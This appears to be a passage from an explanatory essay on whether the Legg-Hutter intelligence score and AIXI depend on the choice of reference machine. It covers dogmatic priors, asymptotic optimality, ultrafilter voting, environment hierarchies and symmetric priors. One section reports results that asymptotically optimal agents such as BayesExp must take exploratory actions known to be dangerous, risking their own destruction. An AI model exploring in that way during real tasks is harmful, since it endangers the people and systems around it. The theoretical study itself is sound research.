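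### Why experience does not correct an agent

Experience can correct a Solomonoff predictor's bad initial weights because the predictor sees the next symbol whether or not its guess was right. AIXI weights its hypotheses the same way, but it sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, and its initial weights influence which ones it takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the dilemma of exploration, which gives up immediate rewards and may lead the agent into a trap it cannot escape. An agent that expects such a trap therefore has a reason not to explore.

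Leike and Hutter prove this in their Theorem 7. They start with any computable rule of behaviour π and an ordinary universal mixture of environments. They build a special environment that gives the agent exactly the observations and rewards the ordinary mixture would give, as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, the reward is 0 forever. AIXI starts with a weight of 1/2 on the special environment and ε/2 on the ordinary mixture. This weighted combination, called the dogmatic prior, is still a universal prior.

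With ε = 0.01, the special environment has 99 per cent of the total weight, and it still has 99 per cent after a million rounds of following π. Updating moves weight towards whichever hypothesis predicted the observations better, but the special environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions while AIXI follows π. One positive reward after a departure would refute the belief in punishment. But AIXI never departs, because its expected reward for departing is at most 0.0099, even if the ordinary mixture gives the full reward forever. Following π is the better choice whenever its expected future reward, on the zero-to-one scale, is above 0.01.

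The threat works only while the expected future reward from following π stays above a small ε. Below that, AIXI has almost nothing to lose and may try something else. The theorem also needs an agent that values future rewards. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that looks only one round ahead still succeeds at sequence prediction, because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect it.

The resulting behaviour can be worse than random guessing. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and π gets every third bit right. If the sequence is all ones, π could guess 1, 0, 0 repeatedly. AIXI follows π and earns an average of 1/3 per round, while an agent that tosses a coin earns 1/2. AIXI observes a one every round, but its prior leads it to expect that guessing 1 when π guesses 0 would end its rewards permanently.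 Likewise, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI at one slot machine forever if that machine pays something on average, even if another pays much more.

AIXI's estimate of the value of its own behaviour still converges to the truth while it keeps behaving that way. In the guessing game, it will correctly expect about 1/3 a round. Its mistake concerns actions it never takes, so its own record contains no evidence of the mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI does not converge to acting optimally.

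The invariance theorem holds throughout. For ε = 1/512, the dogmatic prior divides all the ordinary weights by 1,024, which is equivalent to adding a ten-bit compiler. The compiler in the other direction must describe π and the punishment, so it may be long, but its length is finite.

### An AIXI near the bottom of the scale

With the dogmatic prior, an AIXI can also be built that an ordinary examiner would rank near the bottom (Leike and Hutter, Corollary 13). The construction starts with the agent that minimises expected reward on the examiner's machine. This agent is AIXI with every reward r replaced by 1 − r, so it is just as hard to compute. But as with AIXI, a finite table of its actions in the first k rounds can match its score as closely as needed if k is large enough.

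The table can then serve as the rule π. The worst agent's expected reward is positive after any history of at most k rounds, because the ordinary mixture includes an environment that reproduces that history exactly and then gives reward 1 in every later round. There are only finitely many such histories, so we can choose a positive ε below the smallest of these expected rewards. With the dogmatic prior for this π and ε, AIXI follows the table for k rounds and gets nearly the lowest score on the examiner's machine.

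This AIXI is the best agent by its own weights. Corollary 14 pushed an ordinary AIXI's score to nearly 0 by rigging the weights used to score it. Here the scoring weights are ordinary and the weights inside AIXI are rigged, so choosing a sensible machine for the test does not guarantee that an AIXI agent will do well on it. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

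Applied to both AIXIs on both machines, the ratio bound implies that an AIXI built for one machine scores at least 1/2^(c₁ + c₂) of the best possible score on the other. If the two compilers total 20 bits, that minimum is roughly a millionth of the best possible score. A guarantee this weak doesn't establish which of two agents is more intelligent.

### Which rankings would hold on every machine?

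One could reply that a theory should make only claims that hold on every universal machine. McQueen and Müller discuss a theory of this kind, Müller's form of idealism, in which Solomonoff-style probabilities govern what an observer experiences next. Its statistical claims are "those that are invariant under the choice of universal machine". They add that one has to choose the machine in advance and keep it fixed as data arrive. The claims mainly concern long strings of data, and nobody has defined exactly how long. McQueen and Müller compare this to calculations that are valid only when some quantity is "small", which physicists use successfully without defining "small" exactly.

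This defence is reasonable for prediction, because informative statements pass the test. For example, on every universal machine, the probability that a long run of ones continues with another one approaches 1 as the run grows. McQueen and Müller do not discuss intelligence scores, and very few statements about those scores pass the same test.

No strict ranking of two agents holds on every machine, because a buddy environment with enough weight can reverse it. The AIXI built for a given machine always comes first on that machine, but "AIXI" refers to a different agent for each machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which still treats Υ as a formal definition of machine intelligence, says only that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI "under this prior".

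Comparing intelligence scores only up to a constant factor makes the problem worse. Specialists in algorithmic information theory normally state probabilities this way, which is informative when one constant has to work for infinitely many strings whose probabilities shrink towards zero. But intelligence scores all lie between 2^(−h) and 1, so allowing a factor of 2^h makes every agent's score equivalent, from the agent that minimises reward to AIXI.

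Some rankings hold under every weighting if the examiner limits the environments first. For example, when the examiner left out the pool, the dolphin came last under every weighting. That result does not depend on the invariance theorem.

Another possibility is to agree on one machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would settle on because it stands out, while everyone keeps writing programs in their preferred language. The machine can be chosen to keep the compilers needed for the paper's proofs short, so the exact choice makes little difference to the paper's bounds on prediction. If everyone used the same machine, they would also get the same intelligence ranking, but agreeing on a different machine could still reverse it.

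## Does the weighting stop mattering in the long run?

An intelligence score has no growing body of data to make up for a bad reference machine, but other things could grow. Agents could become more capable or get more time to learn, or the examiner could count so many environments that no finite group of them matters. Each possibility supports a different claim that rankings become independent of the weighting in the limit ("asymptotically").

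### More capable agents

If a series of agents came closer and closer to the highest possible value in every environment, their scores would approach the best possible score under every universal prior. This is because, however small the margin, a finite set of environments carries all but that margin of the weight, and the later agents would be nearly perfect in all of those environments. The weighting would affect only how fast the scores approached the best possible score.

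The one-move trap for AIXI and its mirror image rule out such a series, since each rewards the first action that the other punishes. An agent whose first action is 0 with probability p has a value of p in the environment that rewards action 0 and 1 − p in the other. Its two values always add up to 1, while the two maxima add up to 2, and faster hardware and better algorithms can't close this gap.

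The weights then determine which opening is better. Suppose machine X gives these two environments weights of 1/4 and 1/16. If we count only these two, the best agent opens with action 0 and scores 1/4. On machine Y, which swaps the weights, that agent scores 1/16, and an agent that opens with the other action scores 1/4.

*From AGI to ASI* mentions algorithms that approximate AIXI more closely as their computing power increases. Each one approximates the AIXI defined by a particular machine. As an agent gets closer to the AIXI of machine X, its score under the weighting of another machine Y approaches that AIXI's own score under Y, which can be nearly 0.

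### More time to learn

An agent that starts badly might still learn from its mistakes if it lives forever. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, gave two definitions of eventual success. Both use the gap between the reward an agent can expect from now on and the most any agent could expect from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment, the average of the gaps over all rounds so far shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of rounds it spends on them shrinks to zero.

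*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the difference with two slot machines, one that pays out two-thirds of the time and one that pays out a third of the time. The strong definition requires the probability of picking the better machine to approach 1, while the weak definition only requires the share of rounds spent on that machine to approach 1.

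Neither definition uses weights, because the agent must succeed in each environment separately. Leike therefore called asymptotic optimality the "only nontrivial and objective notion of optimality" for this kind of problem.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, at least for computable discounts. In the first environment in their proof, the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. With γ = 0.95, choosing down six times in a row reduces an agent's expected future reward from 0.5 to at most 0.37, so a strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely many times. The second environment is identical until the agent has finished its last run of six downs. After that, if the agent chooses down six times in a row, the sixth down and every later down give a reward of 1. Starting such a run would raise its expected future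 reward to 0.77, but this agent never completes another one, so its expected future reward stays at 0.5 or below.

Leike and Hutter therefore listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible in 2015, but that turned out to be true only of deterministic agents. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs an agent called Inq that achieves it in every computable environment by exploring at random, as long as there is a fixed limit on how far ahead the agent looks.

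Inq considers expeditions of every length, each designed to teach it as much as possible about which environment it is in. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take that expedition's next step. When it isn't exploring, it maximises expected reward, as AIXI does. In the example with the hidden prize, the hypothesis that six downs unlock something keeps some weight until Inq has tried them, so Inq keeps a real chance of trying them and eventually does. Its starting beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring falls towards zero. A random explorer can let this probability fall towards zero and still explore infinitely often, but a deterministic agent can't, because in any given round it either explores or doesn't.

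The proof requires only that the starting weights give every environment a positive share and leave a finite amount to learn. This is true for any reference machine, so in this sense the choice of machine stops mattering.

Tor Lattimore had already designed BayesExp to be weakly optimal. It behaves like AIXI most of the time, but explores in longer and longer bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly falling threshold. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI itself was weakly optimal, but Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it isn't, because in some environments it stops exploring before it has learnt enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests fixing this with Thompson sampling, where an agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that were the true one, and then draws again.

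Simpler exploration gives weaker guarantees. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) points out that the original optimality proof for Self-AIXI, an AIXI variant that predicts the value of its own actions, relied on unjustified assumptions. Adding random actions at a fixed rate allows a proof without those assumptions, but the agent then only comes within a margin of the optimum that depends on the rate.

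Success also depends on how the agent discounts the future, so an examiner who drops the weights on environments still has to choose weights on time. Lattimore and Hutter give round k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), which makes an agent look further ahead in proportion to its age. Under this discount, no deterministic agent is even weakly optimal. To rule out a hidden prize, an agent of age t would have to explore for another t rounds, and repeating this would take up a share of its life that does not shrink toward zero.

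### Agents in a trap count as optimal

Both definitions compare an agent's performance with the best still attainable from its present position. Suppose one agent opens correctly and another wrongly in the environment where the first move leads to a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. From the second round on, neither can improve its reward, so the gap is zero for both, and we can't use it to tell which agent is more intelligent. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal once it is there.

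Agents that pass are also particularly likely to walk into traps. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues proved that if a strongly optimal agent is in an environment where it can't get near-maximal reward forever, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

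This is because every untried action might lead to a larger reward in some computable environment, so an agent whose guarantee covers all of them has to keep trying everything. A person who never drinks from an unlabelled bottle would fail this standard, which seems to me a flaw in the standard. Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and is guaranteed only to eventually do at least as well as the mentor.

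### Environments where mistakes can be undone

The long-run claim holds up better in environments without traps. An environment is ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other, so an agent that makes a mistake loses only time. Leike and Hutter single out ergodic environments in which the next observation and reward depend only on the current state and action. A Bayesian agent that considers only such environments possible is strongly asymptotically optimal in them if its horizon grows without limit. The dogmatic prior doesn't prevent this, because an environment with permanent punishment isn't ergodic, so the agent doesn't consider it possible.

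Leike has a related result for what he calls recoverable environments. If an agent is asymptotically optimal on average in these environments, its total loss relative to the best agent, counted from the first round, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For instance, it might lose 100 units of reward over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million, so its loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. This is impossible in environments with traps, because one early mistake can reduce the agent's reward in every later round.

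In recoverable environments, the effects of early mistakes fade, but all the agents that meet the criterion have the same long-run average as the best agent. The criterion therefore separates agents that learn from those that don't, without ranking the learners.

Υ does rank agents that perform equally well in the long run, and their order depends on the weights. Suppose one agent needs 20 rounds to master a maze and 60 to master a lock, while another needs 60 for the maze and 20 for the lock. Each earns nothing before it has mastered the task and 1 per round afterwards, so they are equal in the long run. But with γ = 0.95, a task mastered after 20 rounds is worth 0.36 and one mastered after 60 rounds is worth 0.05, so the agent that masters the more heavily weighted task sooner ranks higher.

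### No finite test can check it

Leike remarks that an agent can be "arbitrarily lazy" and still be asymptotically optimal, because any finite number of rounds is irrelevant. An agent that does nothing for a million rounds and then behaves like Inq still qualifies, and a million rounds of superb play don't help an agent that does nothing afterwards. A person who made one decision every second for 80 years would make about 2.5 billion decisions, none of which would affect whether they met the definition.

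No deterministic computer program can be weakly optimal, including one that gets its "random" numbers from a fixed formula. Lattimore and Hutter's environment runs a copy of the program and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent acts differently from the copy, so the program gets nothing where another agent could get the full reward. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with truly random numbers could be weakly optimal, but thought it unlikely. They note that the world is rarely so adversarial, and that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour.

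### Letting the environments vote

The remaining idea is to make every finite set of environments irrelevant. Alexander does this by treating the comparison of two agents as an election. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie. The size of the lead doesn't matter, so a lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001.

With infinitely many voters, counting votes doesn't work, and the election needs a rule for which sets of voters win. Alexander uses an ultrafilter, a collection of winning sets with four properties:

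- The empty set doesn't win.
- If a set wins, every set that contains it wins too.
- If two sets win, the set of environments they have in common wins.
- For every set, either that set or the set of all other environments wins.

In a free ultrafilter, no single environment wins on its own, so no finite set of environments wins either. If two environments won together, the set of all environments except the first would also have to win, because the first can't win alone. The overlap of two winning sets also wins, but here the overlap is the second environment alone, which can't win. The same argument works for larger finite sets.

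The idea comes from voting theory. Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, any method that respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of candidates only by how voters rank that pair must make one voter a dictator. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that infinitely many voters can avoid a dictator, and that the methods which do so correspond to free ultrafilters. In Alexander's version, the voters are environments and the three candidates are "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equal". A dictator would be a single environment, which is a poor basis for comparing intelligence. Alexander proves that for any agent and any single environment, some other agent earns exactly the same reward there by ignoring everything it observes and following a fixed list of actions.

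Under a free ultrafilter, the pool, the puzzles and the code search don't affect whether the dolphin ranks above the human. Together, all the environments of 100 bits or fewer nearly determine Υ on an ordinary machine, but they don't affect this ranking either.

But somebody still has to choose the ultrafilter. Suppose the environments are numbered, and A earns more in the even-numbered ones and B in the odd-numbered ones. Exactly one of these two sets wins, but which one depends on the free ultrafilter chosen, and the four properties don't favour either.

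The same problem arises for any two deterministic agents that behave differently if the voters include all computable environments. A variation on the buddy environment replays the history up to the point where the agents first differ, waits n rounds, and then gives a single reward of 1 if the agent made B's choice. There is one such environment for every n, so infinitely many environments favour B, and the same construction gives infinitely many that favour A. Every infinite set of environments belongs to some free ultrafilter, so either agent can come first, depending on the ultrafilter. A ranking can be independent of that choice only if the set of voters is restricted, for example to a list of chess opponents where A does better than B against all but finitely many of them.

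One of Alexander's theorems shows how much depends on the choice of ultrafilter. A team can be formed from a strong agent and an idle one that repeats the same action forever. The team acts as the strong agent if its first observation is an even number and as the idle one if it is odd. Under every ultrafilter, the team is exactly as intelligent as one of its two members, but which member depends on the ultrafilter.

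Alexander accepts this. He calls the ultrafilter a "catch-all parameter" that covers the examiner's attitude to risk, discounting and other arbitrary choices, and he suggests that different choices may measure different types of intelligence. But an ultrafilter is harder to specify than a reference machine. Anyone can write down a reference machine, whereas logicians have proved that nobody can exhibit a concrete free ultrafilter. Alexander also says that his comparators don't suit human beings, partly because his agents stay the same from one environment to the next, and he warns that applying them to people could be dangerous.

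### A ladder of harder environments

Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) proposed a different solution. Besides objecting to the low weight Υ gives hard environments, Hibbard now objected that Υ counts rewards from the first round, although we let people learn before we judge them.

His test is a guessing game. In each round, the agent and the environment both choose 0 or 1, and the agent wins if the choices match. The agent passes an environment if it wins every round from some point on. Level m of the ladder contains all environments with at most m internal states. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it passes every environment, together with the number of rounds it needs before it stops losing.

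Level 1 contains four environments. One always chooses 0, one always chooses 1, one repeats the agent's previous choice and one reverses it. An agent can pass by keeping a list of all four, guessing the choice that the first one on the list would make, and crossing off every environment that the latest result rules out. It makes at most three mistakes. The same method works at every level, though the list soon becomes unmanageable, with about 10²⁶ rule tables for ten states. No agent with finitely many states can pass every level, because an environment with enough states can simulate it and always choose the opposite of its guess.

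This has two advantages over Υ. The environments on a level need no weights, because an agent has to pass all of them, and counting states needs no reference machine. But the score now depends on the order of the levels, as Υ depends on its weights. An agent that handles every other environment up to level 50 but keeps making mistakes against the opponent that always chooses 1 scores 0.

Counting states is also just one way to measure difficulty. An environment that chooses 0 a thousand times, then 1, and then repeats needs 1,001 states, even though its program is very short and a patient person could learn the pattern by counting. Hibbard's other version, for Turing machines, limits the environments' computing time instead, but he has to choose the order of the functions that set the limits. Both versions measure only an agent's ability to predict.

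A person who slipped once an hour forever wouldn't pass any environment. Hibbard suggests that agents might instead pass by guessing correctly in some fixed proportion of rounds, between half and all. The examiner would then have to choose the proportion.

### AIXI as the upper end of a scale

*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter wrote with twelve colleagues at Google DeepMind, places human-level AI and superintelligence on a continuum that ends with AIXI. It uses "AGI" for a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every domain of human activity. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

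Neither definition uses Υ. The paper calls its use of the score "not literal" and takes from it the idea that intelligence forms a continuum with a known upper limit. Exact thresholds then matter less, as long as ASI scores significantly higher than AGI.

This picture is weaker because the scale depends on the choice of universal machine. Its upper end is different for each machine, and it may not be continuous, since on some machines every deterministic agent scores close to 0 or close to 1.

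The distance between AGI and ASI also depends on the reference machine. Suppose an ASI leads a median human by at least 0.5 on every task of human interest. By the reversal rule, the ASI is guaranteed to score higher overall only if those tasks carry more than two thirds of the total weight. The definition of Υ does not ensure that they do.

The paper notes that people often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit because of the invariance theorem, but adds that the choice may matter in practice. It suggests a possible remedy: collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor or agent on that data.

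Data of this kind should improve predictions, but they don't settle the ranking, because someone has to decide which sources are interesting, and that decision favours some environments over others. A finite record also can't rule out every dogmatic prior. For any such record, there is an environment that agrees with all of it and only afterwards starts punishing departures from a fixed routine, and some machine gives that environment nearly all the weight. The paper says that AIXI solves the exploration problem implicitly, by exploring whenever it expects this to be useful, but with such a machine AIXI may never expect that.

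The paper also considers limiting the tasks to those of current and future human interest, and notes that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. Losing them would matter little for comparing an ASI with a person, since that comparison needs neither AIXI nor a reference machine. A system that does better on virtually every task on the list comes close to dominance, so the weights have little effect on the ranking.

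## Is there a natural weighting that would settle the ranking?

The machines that have reversed the rankings so far look contrived. Hibbard's machine makes almost every program start with a row of zeros, which an engineer would do only to rig a result. Perhaps contrived machines don't matter, because all sensible machines would rank agents in roughly the same order.

Legg and Hutter gave a version of this reply in 2007. Ordinary intelligence tests reflect the culture and values of their designers, who decide how many logic puzzles to include and how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter wanted to base their measure on something that no culture had invented, and chose computation because every model of computation proposed so far can compute the same things. They conceded that this had "not entirely removed the problem", since the order of two agents can change with the machine. But they reported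 that the order of their simple example agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. They didn't prove this, or say exactly which choices are natural.

One proposal is to limit the machine's state-symbol complexity, which is its number of internal states multiplied by its number of tape symbols. A Turing machine's rule table has one entry for each combination of state and symbol, so a small table leaves little room for a built-in chess command. But even a machine with four states and six symbols has 24 entries, and each entry picks one of 48 combinations of symbol to write, direction to move and next state. That makes about 10⁴⁰ possible tables. Most of them aren't universal, but nobody has shown that the universal ones produce the same rankings. A size limit also does little to prevent rigging that needs few rules, such as the one-move trap for AIXI, which only has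 to check a single action.

### Equal weights

Equal weights seem more neutral than weights based on any reference machine, but they are possible only for a finite set of environments. If that set is complete, all agents get the same average score. The best-known result of this kind is the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all finite environments, provided they never try the same action twice.

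A guessing game shows why. Each environment is a sequence of three bits, and the agent guesses each bit before seeing it. Two agents, the copier and the switcher, both start by guessing 0. After that, the copier guesses that the previous bit will repeat, and the switcher guesses that it will change. The table gives their correct guesses.

| Sequence | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 | Average |
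|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Switcher | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

Every other agent averages 1.5 too. Whatever bits have come up so far, half of the sequences that fit them continue with 0 and half with 1, so any guess is right half the time. Unequal weights break the tie. If 000 and 111 weigh 1/4 each and the other six sequences 1/12 each, the copier averages 1.83 and the switcher 1.17. If 010 and 101 get the extra weight instead, the two averages swap.

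Experience doesn't help to choose between these weightings, so past success alone can't justify a preference for simple rules. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* applies the same counting argument to a whole series of learning problems. Even if simple rules have worked in every problem so far, every possible next problem is still equally likely when all possible series have equal weight.

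Hibbard's tie between agents requires environments that never return to an earlier state. He argued that this requirement is less artificial than it sounds, because the physical universe holds at most 10⁹⁰ bits and, by the second law of thermodynamics, never repeats a state. He concluded that a useful measure has to give more weight to environments in which the past is a guide to the future, not that all agents are equally intelligent.

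An examiner could avoid the tie by giving equal weights to a short list of interesting tasks, but the ranking would then depend on how the examiner divides up the tasks. With equal weights on pool navigation, written puzzles and code search, the coding program from the earlier example averages 0.60, the human 0.53 and the dolphin 0.37. Suppose the examiner splits pool navigation into three tasks, using a dark pool, a murky pool and a crowded pool, and each agent does as well in all three as it did in the original pool. The dolphin's average rises to 0.58, while the human and the coding program both fall to 0.40.

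### Short compilers in both directions

Another way to exclude contrived machines is to require short compilers. If an ordinary machine can imitate the new machine with a few extra bits, the new machine can't have much built into it. Leike and Hutter discuss this test and a stricter version that also requires a short compiler in the other direction. They calculate upper limits on both lengths for their two rigged machines: the indifference machine, on which all agents with a lifetime of m rounds tie, and the dogmatic machine, which makes AIXI expect permanent punishment if it departs from a routine π.

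| Rigged machine | Extra bits to run it on the ordinary machine | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(m) + a fixed overhead | m |
| Dogmatic | K(π) + K(ε) + a fixed overhead | about log₂(1/ε) |

If a lifetime is a million rounds, a program on the ordinary machine that describes the indifference machine must include the number 1,000,000. This takes 39 bits in a standard code, and the fixed overhead covers the rest of the description. In the other direction, every ordinary program needs a million extra bits in front of it. The one-way test can therefore accept the indifference machine, but the stricter test rejects it.

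The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. Ordinary programs may need only ten extra bits, as in the earlier example, and a routine such as "always repeat the same action" has a very short description. A machine that deters AIXI from acting can therefore be close to an ordinary machine in both directions, and only a very strict limit would exclude it. Even very small differences can change the ranking. In the three-agent example, changing two program lengths by one bit each put the dolphin ahead of the human.

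Both tests also depend on starting from an ordinary machine. Someone who started from the indifference machine would find the ordinary machine a million bits away and could reject it as contrived. Leike and Hutter conclude that the test "just pushes the choice" to the reference machine.

### Rating machines by how easily others imitate them

Markus Müller looked for a way to weight universal machines without first choosing one as a reference. Leike and Hutter call his 2010 attempt remarkable but unsuccessful. One can picture it as a random walk that starts on any universal machine and feeds it random bits. If the bits happen to spell out a compiler for another machine, the walk moves to that machine and continues. Short compilers come up more often than long ones, so the walk should spend most of its time on machines that others can imitate with short programs. If the share of time spent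 on each machine converged, those shares would form a "stationary distribution", a natural set of weights for the machines.

This works with two machines. Suppose machine A needs a 3-bit compiler to run B, and B needs a 1-bit compiler to run A. The walk then moves from A to B with probability 1/8 and from B to A with probability 1/2. Moves in the two directions balance when the walk spends 80 per cent of its time on A and 20 per cent on B.

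Müller showed that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. Flipping the first bit of everything a universal machine prints gives another universal machine, and if we flip every machine this way, the compilers between them stay the same length. Since every universal machine can run every other, there could be only one stationary distribution, and this symmetry means it would have to give a machine and its flipped version the same share. The same holds for flipping the second bit, the third, and so on, so infinitely many machines would need equal shares, which can't add up to 1. Using a finite list of machines avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the list.

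One might instead average over all universal machines with some arbitrary set of weights and hope that their peculiarities cancel out. Young proves that in sequence prediction this rules out no Solomonoff prior, however strange, because each one is the average of all universal machines under some set of weights. The proof takes any such prior as its target, along with any average over all the machines. Because the target is universal, it contains a small share of that average, say a little more than 1 per cent. Subtracting 1 per cent of the average from the target and scaling up the rest leaves a prior that is still universal, so some universal machine produces it. Giving that machine 99 per cent of the weight and distributing the last 1 per cent as in the original average yields exactly the target.

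Young calls this a partial answer to Hutter's 2009 question of how to identify natural machines. If some class of machines is especially good for induction, it must leave out some universal machines or restrict their weights, and Young doesn't say how. The theorem is about prediction, but as Young notes, it is closely related to the lemma Leike and Hutter used to shift weight between environments, so the argument should carry over to intelligence scores.

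### Symmetry between reward and punishment

Müller's search failed because of symmetry, but symmetry can also be made a requirement for the machine. Legg and Joel Veness proposed a symmetric universal prior in 2013, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. Alexander and Hutter later developed the idea for rewards between −1 and 1, where negative rewards are punishments. Alexander and Pedersen restate and extend these results in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*.

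Every environment has a dual, which is the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. On a symmetric machine, the shortest programs for an environment and its dual have the same length, so they get equal weight. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same way in both, so its scores cancel and it scores exactly 0 overall. Random agents therefore score 0, and so does even an excellent chess program that always tries to win, because chess with a reward for winning has a dual that punishes winning. This is consistent with Legg and Hutter's idea that agents have to learn their goals from rewards.

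Symmetry fixes the zero point of the scale and prevents some ways of rigging the ranking. Suppose the one-move trap gives 1 forever after one action and −1 forever after the other, scaled so that the total stays between −1 and 1. Its dual swaps these rewards, so every agent's rewards cancel across the pair and the trap does not affect the ranking.

Giving each environment the same weight as its dual, which reverses the sign of every reward, doesn't fix the order of agents that respond to their rewards. Suppose agent A presses left after a positive opening reward and right after a negative one, and agent B does the opposite. One environment opens with 0.1, then gives −0.8 for left and 0.8 for right. Its dual opens with −0.1, then gives 0.8 for left and −0.8 for right. A earns −0.7 in the first and −0.9 in the second, while B earns 0.9 and 0.7.

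We can easily build a symmetric machine that favours B. Let the two-bit programs 10 and 11 run these two environments, and let every other working program consist of 00 followed by a program for some symmetric machine. The two environments put B ahead by 3.2 × 1/4 = 0.8. A can gain at most 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 in the remaining environments, so B ranks first. If we swap left and right in both environments, A ranks first. Alexander and Hutter's proof includes a mechanical procedure for making any universal machine symmetric, so we can make as many symmetric machines as we like.

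Alexander and Pedersen analyze a machine that is symmetric except at one point. The program 1 runs a chosen environment, 01 runs its dual, and every other program begins with 001. The chosen environment therefore has a weight of 1/2 and its dual 1/4. For agents that ignore their rewards, the contributions of all other programs still cancel, so their score is exactly a quarter of their value in the chosen environment. This is one of the few cases where anyone can calculate Υ exactly.

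One machine is built around an environment called a Garden of Eden, which starts with a reward of 1 and takes it away the first time the agent performs a forbidden action. An agent that never performs the action scores 1/4, and an agent that always performs it scores 0. A second machine, built around a garden that forbids the other action, can reverse their order. Programs from the original symmetric machine need only three extra bits on either machine.

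The machine also produces an odd tie. One agent performs the forbidden action with a probability of 1 per cent in each round, another with a probability of 99 per cent. After 100 rounds, the first has a 37 per cent chance of still having its reward, and the second has practically none. But over infinitely many rounds, both lose it with probability 1, so both score 0. Alexander and Pedersen break the tie with hyperreal numbers, constructed from a free ultrafilter, which allow for infinitely small differences. They acknowledge that discounting would also break it. Even with discounting, though, the single environment would still decide the ranking.

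They expect some readers to call the machine too contrived to matter. They reply with the conjecture that similar paradoxes probably exist on familiar machines, where the sum is too hard to calculate.

### Is simplicity the right basis?

All these proposals except equal weighting rest on the assumption that simpler environments should count for more, but they measure simplicity differently. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject that assumption. They welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to define intelligence by success in many environments, but object to basing it on Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" rather vague, say that people interpret it in very different ways, and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. In their view, science gives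 reason to think that simplicity and complexity coexist, as when elementary particles combine to form galaxies.

The first objection does not apply once someone has chosen a machine, because program length is then exact. Without a machine, the objection is stronger than Dominitz and Manski suggest. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out that any set of probabilities can be presented as a preference for simplicity, because some code always gives the likelier possibilities shorter descriptions. If an examiner gives the pool a weight of 1/2 and the puzzles 1/4, a code can describe the pool in one bit and the puzzles in two. The pool then counts as simpler, so Occam's razor appears to support the dolphin.

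A defender of Υ might answer the second objection by saying that Υ doesn't depend on any claim about which environments are common. It only rewards agents for using Occam's razor, which most people consider intelligent. But agents that use the razor score well because the weights favour simple environments, so their scores can't show that using it is intelligent.

Dominitz and Manski cite one justification, from Tom Sterkenburg in 2025, that doesn't assume the truth is simple. It comes from statistical learning theory, where a learner that chooses from a small set of hypotheses can be expected to do about as well on new data as on old data. This is a good reason to prefer small sets, but it doesn't determine which small set to use. *Understanding Generalization* illustrates this with arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers start again at 0 after 18. The rules x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both fit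 the data 4 → 4, 8 → 8 and 11 → 11. The first belongs to a family of 361 straight-line rules, and the second to a family of 361 rules that all begin with x³ − 4x². Most people find the second family contrived, but the theory gives no reason to prefer the first, because the two families are the same size.

### Agreeing on a machine

If no machine is natural, people could still agree to use the same one. Hibbard suggested an ordinary programming language with built-in operations on numbers. Numbers describe much of the physical world, so a language that handles them easily gives more weight to environments that resemble it. Hibbard didn't claim the language was neutral. He thought this weighting was an advantage because our idea of intelligence comes from using our minds in the physical world.

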